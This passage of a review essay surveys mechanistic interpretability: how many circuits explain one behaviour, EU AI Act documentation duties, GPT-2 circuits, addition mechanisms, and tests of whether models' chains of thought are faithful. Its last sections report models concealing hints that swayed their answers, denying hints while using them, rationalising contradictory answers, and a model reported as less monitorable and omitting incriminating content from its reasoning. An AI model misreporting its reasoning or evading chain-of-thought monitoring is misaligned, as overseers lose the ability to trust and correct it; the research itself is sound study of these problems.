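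Makou and colleagues found a shared core while Chen and colleagues found almost none, probably in part because their searches had different aims. Makou and colleagues kept connections whose removal would have changed the model's probabilities for the next word. Chen and colleagues mainly rewarded circuits for choosing the right name, and in some tests deliberately made the circuits differ. Chen and colleagues' results therefore show how different working circuits can be, but don't measure how much they usually differ when researchers try to match the full model closely.

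### How much of a group of neurons matters

A demonstration can also involve a group of neurons without a full circuit. The interpretability company Goodfire asked a language model a riddle about *The Lion King*, and the model answered "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change needs. He used three smaller models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and groups of 12 neurons. He could test every subset of a group because there are only 4,096.

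Yavuz asked models who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, which requires identifying Simba first and then Scar. Yavuz then replaced the activity of 12 selected neurons with their activity on the simpler question of who the main character is. Across similar two-step questions, this made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did. The full group was seldom necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough.

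In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This can happen without two separate mechanisms if the neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" by 1 point. If the preference starts at 3.5 points, any four neurons will reverse it, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If it starts at 7.5 points, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four. The neurons work the same way in both cases, and only the starting preference differs.

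Yavuz's measurements roughly fit this picture. A subset's effect was mostly the sum of its neurons' effects, scaled down somewhat. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model's preference was weak, but in only 4 of 13 where it was strong. He chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so this difference needs checking on new questions. If it holds, many of the separate subsets are parts of one additive mechanism, and a single account could cover them all.

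Another experiment casts doubt on the usual evidence for such groups. In a small model that answered questions about capital cities, switching off 12 selected neurons reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while switching off random neurons had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions also had almost no effect, because their activity hardly varied from question to question. The model depended on these neurons, but Yavuz found no sign that they held information about any particular city. A researcher who compared them only with random neurons could have reported a group specific to Paris.

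Yavuz's results cover only the 12 neurons he selected for each question. Other neurons may offer further alternatives, and larger models may behave differently.

### One behaviour analysed 15,840 times

Two competent researchers might also get different circuits because they chose different settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as a product of both the model and the procedure, and notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain their circuits are. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much the settings matter for GPT-2 on the task with the two names.

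He varied seven choices, such as how to switch off a connection, how to score a circuit and how to word the sentences. Every option came from published software. His preregistered plan had 18,480 combinations, but one search method crashed, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required standard. The other 7,561 produced a result.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Each statement recorded whether the behaviour came mainly from the early, middle or late layers of the network, and whether the circuit was small, medium or large. Mahale counted how often two analyses led to different statements. If ten analyses produced one statement five times, another three times and a third twice, 31 of the 45 pairs (69 per cent) would differ.

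Among the 7,561 circuits, 73.2 per cent of pairs differed. The most common conclusion, in 41.1 per cent of the results, was that the behaviour lay in the early layers and in a large circuit. The next most common, in 28.5 per cent, was that it lay in the late layers and in a small circuit. Requiring everyone to score circuits in the same way reduced the disagreement only to 59.4 per cent, and no other single setting mattered as much.

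The size of the circuit mattered more. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, 27.1 per cent of pairs still led to different statements about the layers. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, probably because a circuit that large includes something from almost every part of the model. All the differences came from smaller circuits, which are also the only ones a person could hope to read.

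Mahale also compared the results with random sets of connections of the same sizes. Among sets of equal size, 27.5 per cent of the discovered circuits' statements differed, including any difference in size class, against 42.3 per cent for the random sets. Pooling all sizes makes the random sets look more consistent, with 67.7 per cent of pairs differing, but this is misleading because random sets of 1,000 or more connections touch every component and always give the same statement. The circuits therefore contain information about the model, but not enough for two analysts to agree reliably.

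Makou and colleagues' work suggests the objection that Mahale's circuits might look different and still do the same thing. Mahale answers that any two of his circuits gave the right name for the same sentences hardly more often than chance would predict. But many of his circuits barely worked. Accuracy was about 51 per cent for the smallest circuits, close to guessing, and rose to 95 per cent for the largest. A third of the results came from circuits with only ten connections. Two circuits that perform near chance will succeed on different sentences, so the low overlap is weak evidence about whether two working circuits share a mechanism.

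The same weakness affects the figure of 73.2 per cent. A careful analyst would reject a circuit that can't do the task, and Mahale does not report how often the statements differ when both circuits can do it. The figure is best read as a warning about what current software allows. It also comes from one author's work on one small model and one task. He planned to repeat the work on a second model but had not done so when he published the preprint.

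### What EU law asks for

Mahale's statements refer to the European Union's AI Act. Annex IV requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that involve such systems. Mahale proposes including a statement about a circuit in the documentation only if at least 80 per cent of defensible analyses agree on it, or 90 or 95 per cent under a stricter rule. His most common statement reached only 41.1 per cent.

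The law does not require circuits, however. The European Commission's *Annex 4* lists the "general logic" as a design specification, alongside the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise. A lender could probably meet much of this requirement by describing how it built its model. Mahale's results matter most if a provider goes further and offers a circuit as evidence of what the trained model does.

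Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, moving the start date of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The documentation duty will therefore cover the lender in the loan example if it operates in the EU.

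It is less clear when people can use the right to an explanation. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's summary, the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and another firm's summary, Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, notes that dates the amendment does not address stay the same. The right may therefore have applied since August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define them.

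### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation only needs to be useful. A developer who wants to stop an unwanted behaviour can use any group of neurons that controls it, even if another group would also work. Physicists accept something similar in mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe motion differently but make the same predictions. Chen and colleagues also think that circuits remain meaningful, as long as researchers present each as one way of doing the task and not as *the* mechanism.

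This reply is convincing when the developer has tested that particular use. Yavuz's groups of neurons, for example, had similar effects when he rephrased a question but much weaker effects on other questions. A developer who relied on such a group would need to know about that limit, but not whether the group was unique.

The reply works less well when someone wants to know what the model actually does. Suppose an auditor asks whether a lender's model uses applicants' ethnic origin. Two circuits might both reproduce the model's decisions even though only one includes that information. Unlike the two versions of mechanics, these circuits predict different results if only the ethnic origin changes, so they can't both be right. If they are equally accurate on the test cases, the auditor still needs to test the model directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend.

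Stricter tests could also reduce the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity will be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation for having one more neuron than its rival. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, so researchers would have to show that anything left out makes no difference. A circuit that works alone would then fail if another part of the network also contributed. Researchers would have to combine the two into a larger description, more complete but harder to read. The paper does not count how many of its explanations would pass this test.

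Chen and colleagues' results give some support for stricter tests. They ran one search method repeatedly, and when a circuit only had to choose the right name, the two least similar circuits had an overlap of 6.4 per cent. When a circuit had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 34 per cent, though the circuits were still far from identical. Yavuz's test with other capital questions was also stricter than the usual comparison with random neurons, and it ruled out an explanation that the usual comparison would have allowed.

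Training a network on more tasks might also reduce the number of explanations that fit each one. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons in each hidden layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then did not change significantly. They had expected a fall because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare neurons. The experiment varied how many gates a network learned, but each explanation still had to cover only one gate.

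Requiring one explanation to cover several gates might rule out more candidates, but how many depends on how much of the network the gates share. If two gates share a neuron, for instance, a joint explanation can't treat it as "not both" for one gate and "neither" for the other. But if the gates use separate neurons, any explanation of one can be combined with any explanation of the other, so ten explanations of each would give a hundred joint explanations.

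## Case studies of language models: whether accounts of different behaviours join up

If a network uses the same components for several tasks, an explanation of how it does one task limits the possible explanations of the others. Researchers have found such shared components in language models. But knowing that tasks share components doesn't tell us how the network does any of them, and a coherent account must also predict new cases.

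### How GPT-2 picks the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the two-name task from the previous section ("Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to") a standard test with their paper *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads. At each word, an attention head gives different weights to the words so far and copies information from those with the most weight. The model also has layers of neurons, which process the information at each word separately.

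Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads that carry out three steps. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer a final group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To find these heads, the researchers ran the model on a sentence and replaced one head's activity with its activity on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If this reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", the head had contributed. They began with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards. When they set every head outside the circuit to its average activity, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name.

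Two heads lowered the score of the right name. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, the preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads did the copying instead.

The circuit also failed the hardest test. The researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should affect both equally if the circuit is complete. The effects were equal for random sets of heads, but by searching deliberately, the researchers found sets that left a gap of up to 87 per cent of the original preference. The account omits the neurons, although the model could not do the task without the later neuron layers. Mahale and others used different methods and obtained different circuits for the same behaviour.

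It did, however, lead to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent normally. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

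### The same heads in a second task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether the circuit does anything besides naming people. They argue that if every task had its own circuit, the full collection would be no easier to understand than the model itself. They used the larger GPT-2 Medium and first confirmed that it has a similar circuit for names.

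In the second task, the model reads that a table holds, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 heads that mattered most in either task, 25 (78 per cent) mattered in both. In both tasks the model detects a repeated word and uses it to decide what to copy. It ignores the repeated word in the task with names, but uses the repeated word "pencil" to find the right colour in the other task.

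GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. Merullo and colleagues noticed that the heads that steer the model away from the repeated name were also active here but spread their attention over all the colours. They therefore forced three of these heads to attend only to the two wrong colours. They did the same with a "negative" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

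| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| The negative head | 78.1% |
| The three steering heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that the two tasks share a mechanism, because the researchers gave the model information about which colours were wrong. The negative head would help with that information either way. The effect on the heads that copy the answer is more convincing. The researchers had not altered these heads, but they attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The circuit for names predicts this, so in this case an explanation of one task correctly predicted the model's response in another.

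The overlap of 78 per cent is not typical. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because its strategy looked similar to the one for names. In another task they studied, the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Only 3 of the 18 components in the circuit for this task also belonged to the circuit for names. The circuit for naming a country's capital shared 4 of its 16 components with both original tasks, mostly heads that copy the answer at the end.

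Overlap also fell in larger models. The name and colour tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the XL heads still did the same kind of job in both tasks. An account that covers both tasks in larger models may therefore have to describe functions that several heads can perform, because a list of particular heads would miss the similarity.

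### Several puzzling findings about one head

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the heads that lower the score of the right name, in the eleventh of the smallest GPT-2's twelve layers. They tested it on ordinary web text and found that it mainly stops the model from repeating words. These heads look like a fault when names are the only task studied.

One example is the prompt "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the task with two names, the name movers predict "Mary", a word already in the sentence, so the head lowers the score of "Mary" too, but usually not by enough to change the answer.

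To measure how much of the head's work this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the result with removing its direct effect on the output altogether:

share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression left) / (change in predictions with the head's direct effect removed).

The result was 76.9 per cent. They also examined the head's weights, which don't depend on any choice of text. For 85 per cent of the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary, when the head attended to one, it was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

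Copy suppression also accounts for a finding from text in which a random sequence of words repeats. Some heads lower the score of the word that would continue the repetition, and the head that McDougall and colleagues studied did this more strongly than any other in the model. Copy suppression also helps to explain why switching off the name movers had so little effect. Without them, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so this head and a similar one stop lowering the name's score. The two heads accounted for 39 per cent of the model's recovery. Most of the rest came from heads that began copying the name, through a different mechanism.

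This account is coherent because one description covers findings that researchers made separately, and it also holds on text unrelated to names. But it covers only one of 144 heads. McDougall and colleagues cannot say exactly when the head acts or how strongly, and they found only weaker versions of the behaviour in some other models.

### A neuron with three meanings

Testing a component on varied text matters because a narrow sample can make it look simpler than it is. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) looked for the meaning of individual neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model, by collecting the sentences that activated each neuron most and checking whether they had anything in common.

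In a collection of online questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a collection from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Anyone who used only one collection would have had a clear and convincing interpretation. The neurons the researchers annotated showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

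The most damaging result comes from comparing neurons with random directions, which are combinations of neurons with random weights and would not be expected to match a concept. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences for 80 per cent of the neurons and 82 per cent of the random directions, compared with 14 per cent of sets of sentences chosen at random. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

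Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons for this. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the model's internal space, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next.

For about a quarter of the neurons, a given word became steadily more or less common along the neuron's direction within a single collection. This happened in both the novels and the Wikipedia questions for 7.4 per cent of neurons. We would expect about 6 per cent (0.270 × 0.227) if the results in the two collections were unrelated, so little of the pattern carried over from one collection to the other.

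The result complicates claims about reuse, because two tasks may activate the same neuron without the neuron doing the same thing in both. Merullo and colleagues had stronger evidence because they changed what the shared heads did and observed the effects. Bolukbasi and colleagues show that researchers can be misled if they only look at which inputs activate a component.

### Rival accounts of addition

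Addition is a good test of whether accounts join up, because several teams have explained it in overlapping sets of models and reached different conclusions.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" to Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3, all of which have public weights. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and later layers of neurons compute the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to get the answers right.

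Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these neurons implement many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every number in that range.

Such rules can combine to produce an exact answer. Suppose that for 36 + 59, one neuron adds a point to every answer from 90 to 99 and another adds a point to every answer ending in 5. Only 95 gets both points.

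The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell less on problems outside the rule. The model still solved many of the problems the rule covered, because several rules apply to each problem and some neurons don't respond to every problem that their rule covers.

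An explanation of how a model adds should also predict which sums it will get wrong, but this account does so only weakly. Nikankin and colleagues thought the model might fail on problems to which too few rules applied, but the problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was only slightly lower on the failures.

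Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more unified mechanism. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, two of which Nikankin and colleagues also studied. In their account, the model represents a number partly by its size and partly by its positions on several dials, each returning to its start after a fixed number of steps. On a dial with ten steps, 36 sits at 6 and 59 at 9. Turning the dial through both amounts gives 15 steps, which is one full turn and 5 more, so the answer ends in 5.

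A network can represent a dial position by its sine and cosine. For a dial with *T* steps, it can then combine two numbers *a* and *b* using the standard identity

cos(2π(*a* + *b*)/*T*) = cos(2π*a*/*T*) cos(2π*b*/*T*) − sin(2π*a*/*T*) sin(2π*b*/*T*).

An earlier study, by Zhou and co-authors in 2024, had also found such repeating patterns. Nikankin and colleagues accept the finding but call it only part of a more complex mechanism.

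Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper describes two sets of paths that run in parallel when the model adds 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit from the last digits of the two numbers, as if looking up "6 and 9" in a table. The model combines the two results to get 95, but when asked how it did the sum, it described carrying the one.

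| Account | Models studied | How the model gets the last digit of 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Many rules | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | separate neurons respond to patterns in the numbers or the answer |
| Dials | Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | one operation combines the positions of 6 and 9 |
| Parallel paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | an entry for "6 and 9" gives 5 |

Much of this disagreement may be a difference in description. A neuron that is active when the answer ends in 5 is described as following a rule in one account and as reading a dial in another. Anthropic's approximate path also resembles the rules for ranges in the example above, and its exact path resembles the rules for last digits. Because Anthropic studied a different model, its account could differ from the others without any of them being wrong.

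The accounts do conflict over whether the neurons share a common calculation. If the model uses dials, a few numbers describing the dial positions should predict the activity of all the important neurons, but if it relies on unrelated rules, those numbers should fail to predict much of that activity. Kantamneni and Tegmark report evidence for the dials, including tests in which they replaced the model's internal representation of a number with one reconstructed from dial positions. This evidence doesn't rule out that the model also uses other methods.

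Researchers could compare the two accounts directly in one of the shared models, such as GPT-J. They would replace each important neuron's activity with the value that the dial account predicts, then repeat the test with the values that the rules predict. They would test sums that were not used to fit either account, including some that the model gets wrong. The better account would reproduce more of the model's answers, including its mistakes. If both did equally well, they would probably be two descriptions of one mechanism.

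Another test could distinguish between the dials and Anthropic's table. Removing the table's entry for 6 and 9 should affect only additions of numbers ending in those digits, whereas disturbing a dial should affect additions with many different last digits. One complication is that Anthropic's method looks for features that are active only occasionally, so it could divide one smooth operation into separate entries that the model doesn't have.

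None of these accounts covers arithmetic as a whole. Nikankin and colleagues found that, for each of the four basic operations, about 45 per cent of the important neurons were unique to that operation, so the operations share only some of their components. The models they studied also treat a number such as 226 as a single unit, and a model that reads one digit at a time might add differently.

### Two conflicting accounts that were both partly right

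*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier conflict of this kind. Two peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. Wu and colleagues (2025) later found that both explanations were partly correct but could not be compared because the studies had used different methods.

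The dispute was about small networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, for example one rearrangement of five objects followed by another. Adding numbers on a dial is a simple case of the same problem. Chughtai and colleagues thought the networks turned each rearrangement into a table of numbers and multiplied the tables, much as the network in the dial account combines sines and cosines. Stander and colleagues thought the networks checked which subsets the rearrangements belonged to, which is closer to following rules.

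The rival accounts of addition could be compatible in a similar way. This is only an analogy, though, because the small networks learned a single exact task, while a language model learns from all kinds of text.

Lan and colleagues want researchers to keep a shared, revisable record of replications, failed tests and criticisms, along with the assumptions behind each claim. They point out that changing how an experiment is scored can change which components appear most important. A shared record would make it easier to see when two teams have measured different things, but to settle the question of addition, someone would also need to run both accounts through the same test.

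### Many behaviours of one model

Anthropic's study is useful here because it applied one method to many behaviours of the same model. The researchers built a replacement for the model's neuron layers out of features that are easier to label, such as "Texas" or "ends in 6". For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the features influenced each other, and tested parts of it by changing the features' activity in the original model.

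For example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another case, features for a rhyming word were active before the model began the line that would end with that word. In a third, the model used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

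In these cases, the model often goes through intermediate steps that it doesn't write down, and several paths often contribute to one answer. Some features also reappear in unrelated tasks. The features for adding 6 and 9 were active in text with no written sum, such as a citation in which the year of publication follows from the journal's volume number. That is good evidence of reuse, because someone who had explained only ordinary sums would not have expected the same features in a citation.

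However, these similarities don't amount to a joint account. The graph for Dallas doesn't help anyone predict how the model will rhyme, and the claim that "several paths contribute" rules out very few possible results. Philip Kitcher requires a pattern of explanation to be stringent, which here means that a joint account would have to specify which paths the model will use for a new kind of question, and what will happen if those paths lead to different answers.

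The method also leaves a lot unexplained. The replacement model only approximates the neuron layers, and each graph includes what it misses as unexplained error. The replacement may also produce the same output as the original model through a different computation, as any surrogate model can. Each graph covers a single prompt, and Anthropic says the graphs gave satisfying insight for only a minority of the prompts it tried.

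Perhaps the most important omission is attention. The graphs take as given which words the attention heads attend to. The account of the two names in GPT-2 has the opposite gap, because Wang and colleagues explained where the heads attend but left the neurons for later work. The arithmetic circuits in Llama 3 needed both heads to bring the numbers together and neurons to combine them. Researchers therefore can't build a full account of a model just by collecting results from both kinds of study, because each leaves out parts that the other's results would need to connect to.

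### Proposals for common structure

Some researchers hope for principles that apply to every behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss several such hypotheses in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals. One is that networks represent concepts as directions in their internal space, and another is that different networks tend to learn similar representations.

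If these hypotheses are right, they will make accounts of different behaviours easier to compare, because researchers will know what kind of object to look for. But they describe only a common format, and two computer programs can store numbers in the same format and do unrelated things with them. We can't predict how a model will answer a new question just from knowing that it represents both "Texas" and "ends in 6" as directions. A direction that looks meaningful in one set of texts can also lose that meaning in another, as with BERT's neuron 221.

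Barez and colleagues also distinguish an "ambitious" approach, which seeks a complete understanding of a model, from a "pragmatic" one, which aims at particular safety tasks. A pragmatic researcher does not need a joint account of different behaviours if a partial one is enough to detect or prevent the behaviour that matters for the task. Predicting how a model will behave in untested situations requires more than a partial account.

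Recent work on reuse makes only cautious claims about how far results carry over. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected attention heads using symbolic prompts and then tested them on questions in ordinary language. The heads still had an effect, which supports partial reuse. But both kinds of prompt required a yes-or-no answer, so the model might reuse the heads only for the final step of producing "yes" or "no", and not for weighing the evidence.

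The same doubt applies to GPT-2. It used most of its copying heads for naming a capital in the tasks about names and colours too, but those tasks had very little of the earlier processing in common with naming a capital. We should expect some overlap between tasks if they all end by copying a word to the output, and we can learn little from it about how the model chose the word.

A better test would use the overlap to predict performance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* describes a 2026 study in which de Varda and colleagues examine whether the overlap between circuits predicts how accurately a model does arithmetic in figures and in words. If it does, researchers could use a model's circuit for one format to estimate how well it will handle the other. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that counting shared heads won't be enough. GPT-2 Medium used most of the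 same heads for names and colours, yet it preferred the right name every time and chose the right colour only half the time. The difference came from what the shared heads attended to, so a prediction would also have to account for that.

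## Tests of what language models say about their own reasoning

Tracing a model's internal steps takes a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Asking the model why it gave an answer takes seconds and can be done for any behaviour. If these self-explanations were faithful, they would be the easiest material for building a coherent account of a model.

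A language model produces an explanation of its own reasoning as it produces any other text, by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Nothing in this process forces the explanation to match the computation behind the answer. During training, the model learns to imitate explanations that people wrote, and developers usually then adjust it towards replies that people rate highly. Both steps reward plausibility, and neither compares the explanation with what happens inside the network.

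A chain of thought is more closely tied to the answer than an explanation written afterward, because the model uses it as input when answering. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested whether answers changed when the reasoning was paraphrased or had mistakes added to it. Answers depended heavily on the reasoning on some tasks, while on others the models mostly ignored it. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. These tests don't establish whether the reasoning is an accurate account, since reasoning that has no effect on the answer can still correctly describe how the model reached it, and reasoning that does affect the answer can leave out other factors that mattered.

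### Incomplete and false explanations

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess a loan application, and the file includes a note that the branch manager favours approval. The model recommends approval and gives the applicant's steady income as the reason. The bank can test this explanation by running the model again without the note, and then with the note but without the income.

| What changes the recommendation | The explanation "steady income" |
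|---|---|
| removing the income only | passes this check |
| removing either one | is incomplete |
| removing the note only | is false |

An incomplete explanation gives a real reason but omits another, while a false one gives a reason that made no difference or describes a step that never happened. If the model added that it had disregarded the note, that would be false in both of the last two cases. An omission matters only if the reader needs to know about the missing factor. For example, an auditor looking for favouritism would need to know about the note.

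### Adding a hint

In a hint test, researchers add a suggestion to a question, see whether it changes the model's answer, and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. The test can show that an explanation omits something that affected the answer, but not whether the reasons it does give also affected the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes early tests of whether models mention hints that change their answers. In 2023, Turpin and co-authors added hints to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The hints systematically changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) then tested six types of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per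 cent. According to Young, further training increased these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and more explicit hints. Each hint pointed to a wrong option. Young counted an answer as influenced if it changed to that option, and calculated

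mention rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the reasoning. The mention rate was 69.7 per cent across 10,276 influenced answers. It ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size. The table also gives results from a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

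| Hint added to the question | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag labels this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

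A sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint because the phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The search would count reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues for the same option on other grounds, but Claude might not. Nearly all the models' reasoning therefore disclosed the hint, but only about half of it presented the hint as a reason for the answer.

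Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint's content. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and adding any sentence to a prompt can change the answer when the model is close to choosing another. If the hint's content had no effect, reasoning that omits it is not unfaithful for that reason. This matters most for the reminder of an earlier conversation, which changed the answer in only 650 of 5,976 runs and had the lowest mention rate.

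DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 74.8 per cent of the time in this study, compared with 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judge and possible updates to the model account for the gap. The rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

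Someone who reads only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint. A simple keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models systematically suppress this information. A more ordinary explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, not to list what had influenced them.

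Researchers disagree about whether a chain of thought is unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it can still be faithful. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an argument that it then actually uses, in which case the reasoning would be incomplete but what it describes would be true. Denying that there was a hint is clearly worse. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint to answer.

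Omissions also matter to developers who read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, better able to control its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### Asking the opposite question

Hint tests use artificial prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions by asking models each comparison question in both directions.

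One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the published example, it reasoned that the river can't be further south because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. By the same reasoning, the salt flat must be south of the river. But when the researchers asked whether it is, the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense.

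| Rule | Is the river south of the salt flat? | Is the salt flat south of the river? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare latitudes | no | yes |
| "South" has no meaning between continents | no | no |
| Model's usual answer | no | no |

The two answers can't both be right in the ordinary sense of "south". Comparing latitudes, as the first explanation describes, would have given the opposite answer to the second question, so the model doesn't follow that rule in general. Someone who read only the first explanation would have predicted the second answer wrongly.

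Both explanations could accurately describe their own runs, even though they contradict each other. The model may have compared latitudes in one run and used the other argument in the next. In that case, both explanations are incomplete, because they leave out why the order of the names changed the argument. The wording might also have affected which facts the model retrieved. That would make the reasoning unreliable, but the explanations could still be faithful.

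Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often lean towards yes or no before they start to reason, and then justify that answer. They found signs of this leaning in the models' internal activity beforehand. Across the models with enough contradictory pairs of answers to compare, the argument changed in a median of 18 per cent of pairs without the selective changes of fact the researchers looked for, so differences in recall can't explain those contradictions. In a median of 52 per cent, only the facts changed, as when a model gives a film two different release dates. The researchers say they have not established what causes what.

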